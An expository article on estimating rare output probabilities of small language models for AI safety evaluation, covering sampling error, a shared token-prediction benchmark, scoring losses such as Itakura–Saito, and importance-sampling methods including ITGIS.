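# Estimating very small output probabilities of neural networks: importance sampling, Gaussian approximations and logit decompositions

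## Why small probabilities cannot be measured by sampling

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a neural network's output has some stated property when that property is too rare to measure by sampling. The usual way to find out how often a program does something is to run it many times and count. If an output occurs once in a hundred million runs, the count will almost certainly still be zero when the available compute runs out. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem for language models since 2024, because a rare output may be harmful. Much of the experimental work uses small models, which researchers can run enough times to count the rare outputs directly and then check estimates that use less compute against the result.

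Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem the form that later work has mostly kept. It starts from an input distribution D, which is a precise recipe for drawing inputs x. A model M turns each input into an output M(x). A yes/no property C equals 1 when the output has the property and 0 when it does not. The quantity to estimate is

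Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The event inside the brackets is the target behaviour. C can be almost anything a computer can evaluate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the hypothetical example of an AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags any suggested action likely to cause large-scale harm. Wu and Hilton point out that even "the model writes buggy code" can become a formal property, by asking GPT-4 whether the code has bugs and checking whether the reply ends in yes. The estimation methods take C as given and do not address the separate, hard question of whether it captures what people actually worry about.

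### Tokens, logits and the margin

In their experiments, Wu and Hilton use a much simpler property, that the model's next token is one particular token. A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the string through a stack of layers to produce a vector of numbers called the final activation. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In Wu and Hilton's models, the final activation has 512 numbers and there are 48,262 logits.

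Under argmax prediction the model outputs whichever token has the largest logit, so the same input always gives the same token. For a target token t, define the margin as the logit of t minus the largest logit among the other tokens. The model predicts t exactly when the margin is positive, and the wanted probability becomes

Pr[z_t(x) − max over i ≠ t of z_i(x) > 0],

where z_i(x) is the logit of token i on input x. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the event in the same way, with a rescaling step (layer normalisation) between the activation and the unembedding.

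A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with unembedding weights (2, 0) for "cat", (1, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 1.5) for "tree". If an input produces the final activation (1, 2), the logits are 2, 3 and 2, so the model predicts "dog" and the margin of "tree" is 2 − 3 = −1. If another input produces (0, 2), the logits are 0, 2 and 3, so the margin of "tree" is +1 and the model predicts "tree". A tally of these predictions records only the sign of the margin, so inputs with margins of −0.1 and −30 both count as zero.

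### The error of a tally

Naive sampling draws n inputs independently from D, runs the model on each, and divides the number of hits by n. Write p for the true probability. Each run is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p, and its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n such flips has variance p(1 − p)/n. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is the square root of that variance. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

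√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derive the relative error of a sampling estimate for engineers who want the failure probability of a bridge or an aircraft. For n runs and a small probability p, the relative error is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of times the event occurs, 100 expected occurrences give a relative error of about 10%, however small p is. A relative error of δ therefore takes about 1/(pδ²) runs.

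Relative error is the right measure here because a bad estimate can have a tiny absolute error. If p is 10⁻⁸, an estimate of zero is useless, yet it is off by only 10⁻⁸. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts an estimate of zero as a substantial error for this reason.

The table below fixes the budget at 65,536 runs (2¹⁶), which is what Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods.

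| True probability p | Expected hits | Relative error | Chance of at least one hit | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 66 | 12% | nearly 100% | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 120% | 48% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0007 | 3,900% | 0.07% | 10¹⁰ |

In the last row, sampling almost always produces no hits, so the estimate is zero, which is too low. About once in 1,500 attempts it produces a single hit, and the estimate is then 1/65,536, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 1,500 times too high.

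Seeing no hits still gives an upper bound on p. The chance of no hits in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 65,536 runs produce no hits, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Beck and Zuev's Bayesian treatment, with a uniform prior on p, gives practically the same bound. If p is actually 10⁻⁸, this bound is 4,600 times too high, and the bound would be the same if p were 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Lowering it to 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million runs with no hits.

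Naive sampling does have one large advantage, which Beck and Zuev stress. Its accuracy does not depend on the number of input dimensions or on whether the triggering inputs are clustered or scattered. Faster methods generally give up some of this robustness, which causes many of their problems.

### Why such small numbers matter

One reason is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions of queries a day for deployed models. If query i produces the behaviour with probability pᵢ, then the chance that at least one of n queries does so is

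1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That makes one harmful output a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. At a billion queries a day, a probability of 10⁻⁸ means ten harmful outputs a day on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adds that many bad outputs are rare only because of safety training, before which models often produce them freely.

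The other reason is that p depends on both the model and the input distribution, so when the distribution changes, p changes too, possibly by a lot. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) gave this as the main motivation. If no input becomes more than R times as likely under the new distribution, p becomes at most R times as large. With R = 1,000, for example, a probability of 10⁻⁸ can rise to at most 10⁻⁵. But an attacker who has found one triggering prompt will keep sending it, and then the behaviour occurs every time.

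Rewording a question may make a harmful answer much more likely even without an attacker. Angell and colleagues had another model reword a set of harmful questions without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The second figure is for the worst of 25 rewordings, and the first is far too small for their check of 10,000 direct samples to confirm. Still, shifts of several orders of magnitude were common in their data.

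Someone in Hilton's audience asked why a probability under an ordinary distribution should be informative about an adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training, where developers search for bad inputs and train on them, faces the same difficulty. A tester who cannot write a convincing trigger could randomise the details and hope that some input in the resulting distribution sets off the behaviour. The tester would still have to specify a distribution wide enough to include a trigger, but would not have to find the trigger itself, which matters most for models whose triggers nobody can find.

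### Random inputs and random responses

In the argmax setting, only the input x, drawn from D, is random, and it determines the model's answer. Chatbots usually sample each token from the probabilities that the logits define, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that a response to a given prompt has property C.

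The two kinds of rarity can produce the same average probability. Suppose one model always gives a harmful response to one query in a million and never to the others, while a second has a 10⁻⁶ probability of giving a harmful response to any given query. Over a large deployment, both produce the same expected number of harmful responses. But an attacker who finds the bad query can exploit the first model repeatedly, whereas the second takes about a million tries whatever the query. If both models switched to argmax prediction, the second would probably never produce the harmful response, since a response that unlikely almost never consists of the top-scoring tokens.

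Whether the randomness comes from the input or from the model's sampling makes little mathematical difference. Hilton remarked that one can treat the model's random choices as extra random bits drawn alongside the input x, which makes the model deterministic again. The 1/√(np) error applies in both cases, and Dorman and colleagues note that for sampled responses too, a direct estimate will almost certainly be zero when the event is rare enough. In practice, the source of the randomness determines whether an estimator has to alter the prompt or the response.

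### Ways around the tally, and the presumption of independence

A few approaches work better than naive sampling. One is to search for inputs that trigger the behaviour, then down-weight each hit by the factor by which the search made it more likely. Another is to run ordinary samples, fit a distribution to the activations or logits, and estimate the rare probability from the tail of the fit. A third is to derive the output distribution from the network's weights, layer by layer, without running any samples.

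Fitting and deducing both need an assumption about how quantities combine where there is no data. The usual one is the presumption of independence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state it in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*: given estimates of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and no knowledge of how A and B relate, we estimate Pr(A and B) as Pr(A) × Pr(B). For numerical quantities, the default is E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]. This is only a default, and anyone who notices a connection between A and B should revise the estimate.

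The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how many samples can be saved by measuring the parts of an event separately. Suppose C holds exactly when three simpler, independent predicates all hold, and each predicate holds with probability 10⁻⁶. The probability of C is then 10⁻¹⁸. Naive sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to observe C, whereas measuring the predicates separately takes about 3 × 10⁶ runs by the post's count.

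That count is a bit optimistic. With a million runs per predicate, the expected number of hits is one for each, and the chance that all three occur at least once is only 25%. Otherwise, the estimated product is zero. A hundred million runs per predicate would give a relative error of 10% on each factor and about 17% on the product. Sampling the full event directly would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs for the same precision, so estimating the factors separately still requires about a hundred billion times fewer runs.

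This estimate depends on the three predicates being independent. If they were all the same event, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low. The post gives a milder example of this failure, a small circuit that takes random bits and outputs 1 when two conditions hold: x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each condition holds with probability 1/4, so presuming independence gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both conditions involve x₂.

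Multiplying the features' probabilities assumes that the features are independent, and the possible error from this assumption grows with the number of features. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100, and multiplies these probabilities to get 10⁻⁴⁰. Ten thousand runs would measure the probability of any one feature to within about 10%. But if the features were always active together, the probability of catastrophe would be 1/100, which is 38 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate.

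Christiano and colleagues use prime numbers to show how an estimate that assumes independence can fail. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2, and the known corrections raise this by only about 30%. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts just as many pairs, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. There is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The predicted probability accounts for chance variation in where the primes fall, but not for the possibility of an overlooked connection between the two events. Relative sampling error can be estimated as 1/√(np), but no similar formula exists for the error from an overlooked connection.

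## The shared benchmark and the scoring of estimates

Researchers can check an estimator of rare probabilities only on events whose probability they have measured some other way, which limits how rare the test events can be. Wu and Hilton built a benchmark within that limit, and Parulekar and Liu reused its models, inputs and reference values in 2026. Most of the numbers used to compare the methods come from this benchmark. How accurate a method appears depends a lot on the formula used to score its errors.

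### Models, inputs and target tokens

The benchmark uses three transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, all with 512-dimensional final activations and the same 48,262-token vocabulary. Their training data came from C4, a large collection of web text, and CodeParrot, a collection of code.

There are eight input distributions, with the short names hex, camel, colon, if, caps, english, spanish and icl. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's plain-language account of the experiments, gives sample inputs for some of them:

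| Name | What the inputs contain | Part of a sample input |
|---|---|---|
| hex | Hexadecimal characters | aa5acbf6aad4688131f9 |
| caps | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation | He screamed: "ESOTTULEBOV.,WR!! |
| english | English words | invent School not found from cm an in |

In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others. An input of k tokens therefore has probability

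p(x) = p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × p_k(x_k),

and every input from a given distribution has the same length. The positions can still differ from one another. In colon, for instance, the inputs are Python tokens and the last one is always a colon. Independence makes the probability of any input easy to compute, which the methods that search over inputs need. It also means that the english distribution contains English words but hardly any English sentences.

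To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often it predicted each token. A single set of runs covers the whole vocabulary, since each input adds one to the count of the token the model predicts. With three models and eight distributions, this took about 100 billion model calls.

They then picked 256 target tokens at random for each model and distribution, from those with a reference probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. On hex, the 2-layer and 4-layer models had only 159 and 135 tokens in that range, so there are 5,926 test cases in total. To avoid tuning their methods to the test cases, they used only the first four distributions during development. Parulekar and Liu used the same split.

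A single token is an artificial choice of target behaviour. ARC concedes that anyone worried about one specific token could block it with a filter, and that the outputs people actually worry about probably involve long stretches of text or actions in the world. But a computer can instantly check whether a single token has appeared, and it is practical to count how often it does.

### Why the budget is 2¹⁶ model calls

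With a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ model calls, naive sampling rarely finds a target token. If the target tokens' probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, it would sample about 6% of the tokens at least once and estimate a probability of zero for the rest.

Wu and Hilton chose this budget partly because it still leaves room for a method with a quadratic gain. Their Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into two parts and combines parts from different samples. It gets n² combinations from n samples, so 2¹⁶ samples give 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations, the same as the number of reference runs. If the combinations behaved like real activations, about four of them would produce a target token with probability 10⁻⁹. Because they share parts, they carry less information than the same number of independent runs, but they can at least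 yield a positive estimate across the whole range.

This budget limits model calls, not total computation. Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, starts from 2¹⁶ sampled activations, as QLD does, but then does 800 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic per target token.

### The Itakura–Saito loss

Squared error, like absolute error, barely penalizes an estimate that is wrong by a large factor when the true probability is very small. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁸ and a method estimates 10⁻⁵, a thousand times too high. The squared error is about 10⁻¹⁰, the same as for an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ when the truth is 10⁻⁵, which is only twice the true value. An average over many tokens would therefore mostly reflect accuracy on the least rare ones.

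Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

L(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio p/q, so a tenfold error in a given direction has the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. Underestimates have a higher loss than overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low has p/q = 10 and a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high has p/q = 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4.

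| Size of error | Itakura–Saito, estimate too low | Itakura–Saito, estimate too high | Squared error in log₁₀, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 10 times | 6.7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 times | 94 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1,000 times | 992 | 5.9 | 9 |

For large errors, the penalty for an underestimate grows in proportion to the error, while the penalty for an overestimate grows only with the error's logarithm. One estimate that is 1,000 times too low is therefore penalised as much as about 170 estimates that are 1,000 times too high. This may suit someone who fears missing a dangerous behaviour, but it also means that a few severe underestimates can largely determine a method's average penalty.

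The last column of the table gives squared error in log space, a symmetric alternative that Wu and Hilton also report. But it is not a proper scoring rule, because reporting one's honest probability does not always minimize the expected loss. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶. The honest probability of the event is the average, 5.05 × 10⁻⁷, which also minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Expected squared error in log space is lowest at 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of the honest probability.

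### Zero estimates and the fitted correction

As q falls towards zero, p/q grows without limit, so a single estimate of zero makes a method's average loss infinite. The methods that search for triggering inputs return zero whenever they find none, which happens often for the rarest tokens. Without a correction, these methods would all have infinite scores and could not be compared.

Wu and Hilton's repair is to pass each estimate x through the function

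x ↦ axᶜ + b

before scoring it. On a logarithmic scale, axᶜ is a straight line, so a shifts all the estimates by a common factor, while c stretches or compresses their range. The constant b acts as a floor. With a = c = 1 and b = 10⁻⁸, for example, an estimate of zero becomes 10⁻⁸, while an estimate of 10⁻⁶ barely changes, to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

They choose a, b and c to minimise the Itakura–Saito loss, separately for each method, model and distribution. To limit overfitting, they use leave-one-out validation, fitting the constants on all the tokens but one, applying them to the token left out, and repeating this for every token.

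A method that returns zero for every token ends up with the same corrected estimate, b, for all of them. This gives the benchmark its baseline, the "optimal constant", which ARC interprets as the performance of naive sampling. The best constant can be worked out exactly. The average loss of a constant q is

E[p]/q − E[ln p] + ln q − 1,

where E is the average over the target tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = E[p], the mean of the true probabilities.

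If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant estimate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, with an average loss of about 2.4. It would be over a thousand times too high for the rarest token and nine times too low for the most common, and each of these errors would give a loss of 6.0. So a method that uses no information about individual tokens can get a fairly low loss, provided it is given the average probability. The comparison is slightly unfair to naive sampling, which does sometimes produce a token with probability near 10⁻⁵, but the difference is probably small.

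Parulekar and Liu object that the correction relies on true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. An auditor estimating the probability of one rare output does not have 255 other outputs with known probabilities to fit a, b and c on. Leave-one-out validation doesn't solve this, because it hides only one token's reference value at a time.

The objection matters because the correction can remove large errors. If a method's estimates are always exactly 100 times too low, its raw loss is 94 per token, but setting a = 100, b = 0 and c = 1 reduces the corrected loss to zero. The corrected scores therefore measure how closely a method's estimates track the true probabilities after calibration. This is useful for comparing research prototypes, but it provides little evidence about whether a raw estimate is accurate.

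An auditor could fit the correction on more common tokens, whose probabilities naive sampling can measure. Parulekar and Liu similarly chose the settings of GA-AMLS using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. A correction fitted on more common tokens would work for much rarer ones only if the method's bias stayed the same, but in their results QLD's bias changes as tokens become rarer.

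### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu propose to score the raw estimates with a different loss, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

B(p, q) = ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate. Its integrand at each point t is the distance from t to the true probability, multiplied by the weight (t + ε)^(−α). The weight is largest near zero, so the loss is larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate of the same size, and this difference increases with α. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0, so an estimate of zero has a finite loss.

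To compare tokens of different rarity, they multiply each token's loss by p^(α−2) before averaging. With ε = 0, this makes the loss depend only on the ratio of estimate to truth. An overestimate by a factor m then costs ∫₁ᵐ (u − 1)u^(−α) du, and an underestimate by the same factor costs ∫₁ᵐ (u − 1)u^(α−3) du. These are equal when −α = α − 3, so the loss is symmetric at α = 1.5. There it works out as

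2(√m + 1/√m − 2),

which is 3.0 for a tenfold error in either direction and 16 for a hundredfold error. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 0 gives half the squared error.

The suggested α is 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing a product, and between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The last range is extreme, since at α = 4 a tenfold underestimate receives about 1,750 times the penalty of a tenfold overestimate, compared with 4.8 times at α = 2. Changing α from 1.5 to 2 makes QLD and GA-AMLS swap places in the ranking. A further parameter, γ, gives rarer tokens more weight by multiplying a token's weight by 10^γ for each tenfold drop in p.

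The value of ε needs some care. If it is too large, it swamps the probabilities under study and the loss no longer depends mainly on the ratio. Parulekar and Liu prove that the distortion stays below a fraction η as long as

ε ≤ (p_min/m_max) × ((1 − η)^(−1/α) − 1),

where p_min is the smallest true probability and m_max the largest error factor considered. With p_min = 10⁻⁹, errors up to tenfold, η = 5% and α = 1.5, the bound is 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which is the value they use at that α.

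This guarantee does not cover estimates of zero, which are wrong by an infinite factor. With the same ε and α, the penalty for a zero estimate is about 30 for a token at 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 for a token at 10⁻⁵. At α = 2, where Parulekar and Liu use ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, the penalties are about 3,000 and 30 million. It seems reasonable to penalize missing a more common event more heavily, but the size of these penalties depends on the evaluator's choice of ε. Parulekar and Liu tested values of ε over four orders of magnitude and found that the scores of the search-based methods fell steeply as ε grew. The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS, which rarely or never return zero, hardly changed.

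They also present the loss as a proper scoring rule. B itself is one, but the factor p^(α−2) weakens this property because it depends on the unknown true p. For the earlier estimator, which has narrowed p down to 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶, the expected loss at α = 1.5, with ε = 0 and the factor included, is lowest at an estimate of 10⁻⁷, as under squared error in log space. At α = 2 the factor is 1, so the estimator does best by reporting its expected value of p, 5.05 × 10⁻⁷. An evaluator who wants to penalize overestimates and underestimates symmetrically therefore has to weaken the incentive to report that expected value.

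Like any score on this benchmark, Parulekar and Liu's loss requires the true probabilities, which it uses to measure the errors and set the weights. But their procedure leaves the estimates as the method produced them.

### Noise in the reference values

The reference values are themselves the result of naive sampling, so the 1/√(np) formula applies to them, with n = 2³². Parulekar and Liu work out the consequences for the rarest tokens:

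| True probability | Expected hits in 2³² runs | Relative error of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

Many target tokens are near the bottom of this table. In Parulekar and Liu's breakdown, 1,310 of the 5,926 test cases, or 22%, have a reference value based on fewer than 20 hits.

For these tokens, even a perfect estimate gets an Itakura–Saito loss of 0.09 if the reference is 48% too high, or 0.17 if it is 48% too low. Both are small compared with the loss for a tenfold error, which is 1.4 or 6.7 depending on the direction of the error. Tenfold errors are common among the methods tested. Noise in the reference matters more when two methods have similar scores, or when γ gives the rarest tokens extra weight. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 hits, some of the close comparisons between QLD and GA-AMLS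 changed.

The lower cutoff can admit tokens whose reference values are too high. A token needs at least five hits to reach a reference value of 10⁻⁹, because four hits in 2³² runs give only 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of getting five or more. It then enters the benchmark with a reference value at least 2.3 times too high, and a method that estimates its probability correctly will appear to underestimate it.

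## Importance sampling over inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target behaviour common, then corrects for the change by weighting each hit by the ratio of the input's original probability to its altered probability. Wu and Hilton built two versions for language models, and on average both did better on their benchmark than methods that extrapolate from activations. In either version, if the altered distribution misses some of the inputs that trigger the behaviour, the estimate is usually too low and can still look precise.

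### The identity and the ideal proposal

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution, and let A be the set of inputs that trigger the target behaviour. The indicator 1_A(x) equals 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. Now pick another distribution q, the proposal distribution, which must give positive probability to every input in A that p can produce. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

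Pr_p[A] = Σ p(x)·1_A(x) = Σ q(x)·(p(x)/q(x))·1_A(x) = E_q[(p/q)·1_A].

To use the identity, draw n inputs from q, run the model on each, add up the importance weights p(x)/q(x) of the hits, and divide by n. An input that q makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is right on average whatever q is, but its variance depends heavily on q. Writing P for the true probability and w for the weight p/q, the variance is

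(1/n)·(E_q[w²·1_A] − P²) = (1/n)·(E_p[w·1_A] − P²).

With q = p, every weight is 1 and the variance reduces to that of naive sampling, P(1 − P)/n. The right-hand form averages the weights over the original distribution, so the variance becomes very large if some triggering inputs are much rarer under q than under p.

The variance is zero when every draw is a hit and every hit has the same weight. Only one proposal does this, the input distribution conditioned on the event:

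q*(x) = p(x)·1_A(x)/P.

Each draw then has weight exactly P, so one draw gives the answer. Nobody can write q* down without already knowing P, but it is still a useful target because it shows that a good proposal must both find triggering inputs and produce them in roughly the proportions in which they occur naturally.

### A worked example

Take a standard normal variable Z and the event Z > 5, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. For the proposal, slide the bell curve over so that it is centred at 5, which gives the normal distribution N(5, 1). Half of the draws now exceed 5. The weight of a draw at x is the ratio of the two densities,

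w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x),

which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6.

The term E_q[w²·1_A] equals e²⁵ × P(Z > 10), or 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is 6.7 times P². The relative error is therefore √(5.7/n), or about 7.5% with 1,000 draws. Naive sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same accuracy.

For a fixed number of draws, the relative error also grows very slowly as the event becomes rarer. For Z > 10, which has probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, 1,000 draws from N(10, 1) still give a relative error of about 11%. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, prove a general version of this for rare events driven by weak Gaussian noise. In their setting, the relative error grows like ε^(−1/4), where ε is the noise strength, so in this example it grows with the square root of the threshold.

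Sampling from a distribution close to that of Z given the event works better than only shifting the mean. Given that Z exceeds 5, the excess Z − 5 is approximately exponential with mean 1/5. If we draw the excess from that exponential distribution, every draw of Z exceeds 5 and the weights are nearly equal. A single draw then has a relative error of about 7%, the same as an estimate from 1,000 draws from N(5, 1).

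### Regions that the proposal misses

If the event is instead |Z| > 5, values below −5 count too, and the true probability doubles to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. N(5, 1) has positive density everywhere, so the identity still holds and the estimate is still right on average. But a draw from N(5, 1) falls below −5 with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so 1,000 draws will almost certainly include no such values and will give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, half the true probability.

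If a draw did land there, its weight would be at least 1.9 × 10¹⁶, and the estimated probability would exceed 10¹³. The average over all possible runs is correct only because it includes such runs, which nobody will see. By the variance formula, sampling from N(5, 1) now has about 6 × 10¹⁶ times the variance of naive sampling. But someone who estimates the error from the 1,000 draws will still get about 7.5%.

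Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general form of this, for events of the kind "Z is above γ or below −kγ" with k between 0 and 3 and the proposal N(γ, 1). The true relative error grows exponentially in γ. With any realistic number of draws, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper part alone, and the error computed from the samples gives no warning. How much this matters depends on how much probability is in the missed part:

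| Event | True probability | Typical estimate from N(5, 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z > 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
| Z > 5 or Z < −6 | 2.88 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3% too low |
| Z > 5 or Z < −5 | 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 times too low |
| Z > 5 or Z < −4 | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 111 times too low |

In the last row, the search has found the less likely of two ways for the event to occur. This can easily happen with a language model, because a search may stop at the first kind of trigger it finds. The second row is harmless, although its theoretical variance is also enormous. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* criticizes variance criteria because they can lead us to reject a proposal over a minor region that it will almost never sample and that hardly affects the answer.

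If the regions are known, we can fix this by drawing from N(5, 1) half the time and from N(−5, 1) the other half, and using the density of this mixture in the weights. For |Z| > 5, the relative error with 1,000 draws is again 7.5%, but the estimates now center on the correct probability. Arief and colleagues prove that such a mixture works for Gaussian inputs in general if it has one component for each "dominating point", which is roughly the most likely point in one local part of the event.

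Finding all of these points is the hard part. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this for piecewise linear neural networks, which include those with ReLU activations. Its algorithm uses integer programming to find the most likely input that triggers the event. It then excludes the half of the input space which that point accounts for and searches again, until no triggering inputs remain. The method needs Gaussian inputs (or mixtures of Gaussians) and an exact description of the network that an optimiser can handle, and a transformer reading tokens satisfies neither condition.

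Even with Gaussian inputs, there can be too many dominating points to handle. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) considers the event that a five-dimensional input lies outside a ball, which has probability about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point. The cross-entropy method, a standard way of tuning a proposal using its earlier samples, underestimated this probability, even though its computed relative error was small after 20,000 samples. The paper's own method, which approximates the event with a neural network, needed between 49 and 153 mixture components, depending on the size of the network. Li and colleagues' guarantees require a single dominating point, a condition they concede is hard to verify in high dimensions.

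### How many draws are enough

Since the variance can be far too pessimistic, it helps to have another measure of how many draws a proposal needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, base theirs on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal q* and the actual one:

L = E_{q*}[ln(q*(x)/q(x))].

"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" shows that about e^L draws are both necessary and sufficient, as long as ln(q*/q) stays close to its average, L, for inputs drawn from q*. With n = e^(L+t) draws, the expected relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus a term that is small when this condition holds. With n = e^(L−t) draws, the estimate is very likely to fall far below the true value.

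For naive sampling, q*/q equals 1/P on every triggering input, so L = ln(1/P) and e^L = 1/P. For Z > 5 and the proposal N(5, 1), L is about 1.6 and e^L is about 5, compared with 3.5 million for naive sampling. These values of e^L give only the rough number of draws at which estimates start to work. Reaching a relative error of 10% with N(5, 1) takes several hundred draws.

The condition fails for the event |Z| > 5 when sampling from N(5, 1). On half of the triggering inputs ln(q*/q) is about 0.9, and on the other half it is about 53. The average is 27, so the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ draws, but it takes about 10²³ draws to see even one value below −5. The formula is therefore unreliable for events with several separate regions. Even where it applies, computing L requires knowing what typical triggering inputs look like.

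A common way to decide whether there are enough samples is to stop when the variance computed from them becomes small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is flawed in principle. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which any problem of a given scale will probably have passed the check, however hard it is. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem is more conceptual than practical. They suggest looking instead at the largest weight's share of the total. A large share means that the result depends on a few lucky draws, but a small share doesn't rule out a region with no draws in it. Among 1,000 draws from N(5, 1), no hit accounts for much more than 1% of the total weight, whether the event is Z > 5 or |Z| > 5.

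### ITGIS: reweighting each token separately

For a language model, a proposal has to be a distribution over token strings. On the benchmark, p(x) is a product of token probabilities p_i(x_i), one for each position. Wu and Hilton's Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps this product form and changes only the token probabilities at each position.

It needs a score for each possible token v at each position i that measures how much v raises the target logit M_t. To get one, write the input as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a single 1, in the column of the token at that position. The gradient of M_t with respect to entry (i, v) then approximates how the target logit would change if v were the token at position i, up to a constant that is the same for every v. Since the effect of a token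 depends on the rest of the input, ITGIS averages the gradient over inputs drawn from the proposal:

s_i(v) = E_{x∼q}[∂M_t(x)/∂x_{i,v}].

The proposal for position i is

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v)·exp(s_i(v)/T),

where T is a temperature that controls how strongly the scores count. (It has nothing to do with the temperature used when sampling text from a model.) As Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, notes, this exponential form gives the best trade-off between a high average score and a small divergence from p, with T as the price per unit of divergence.

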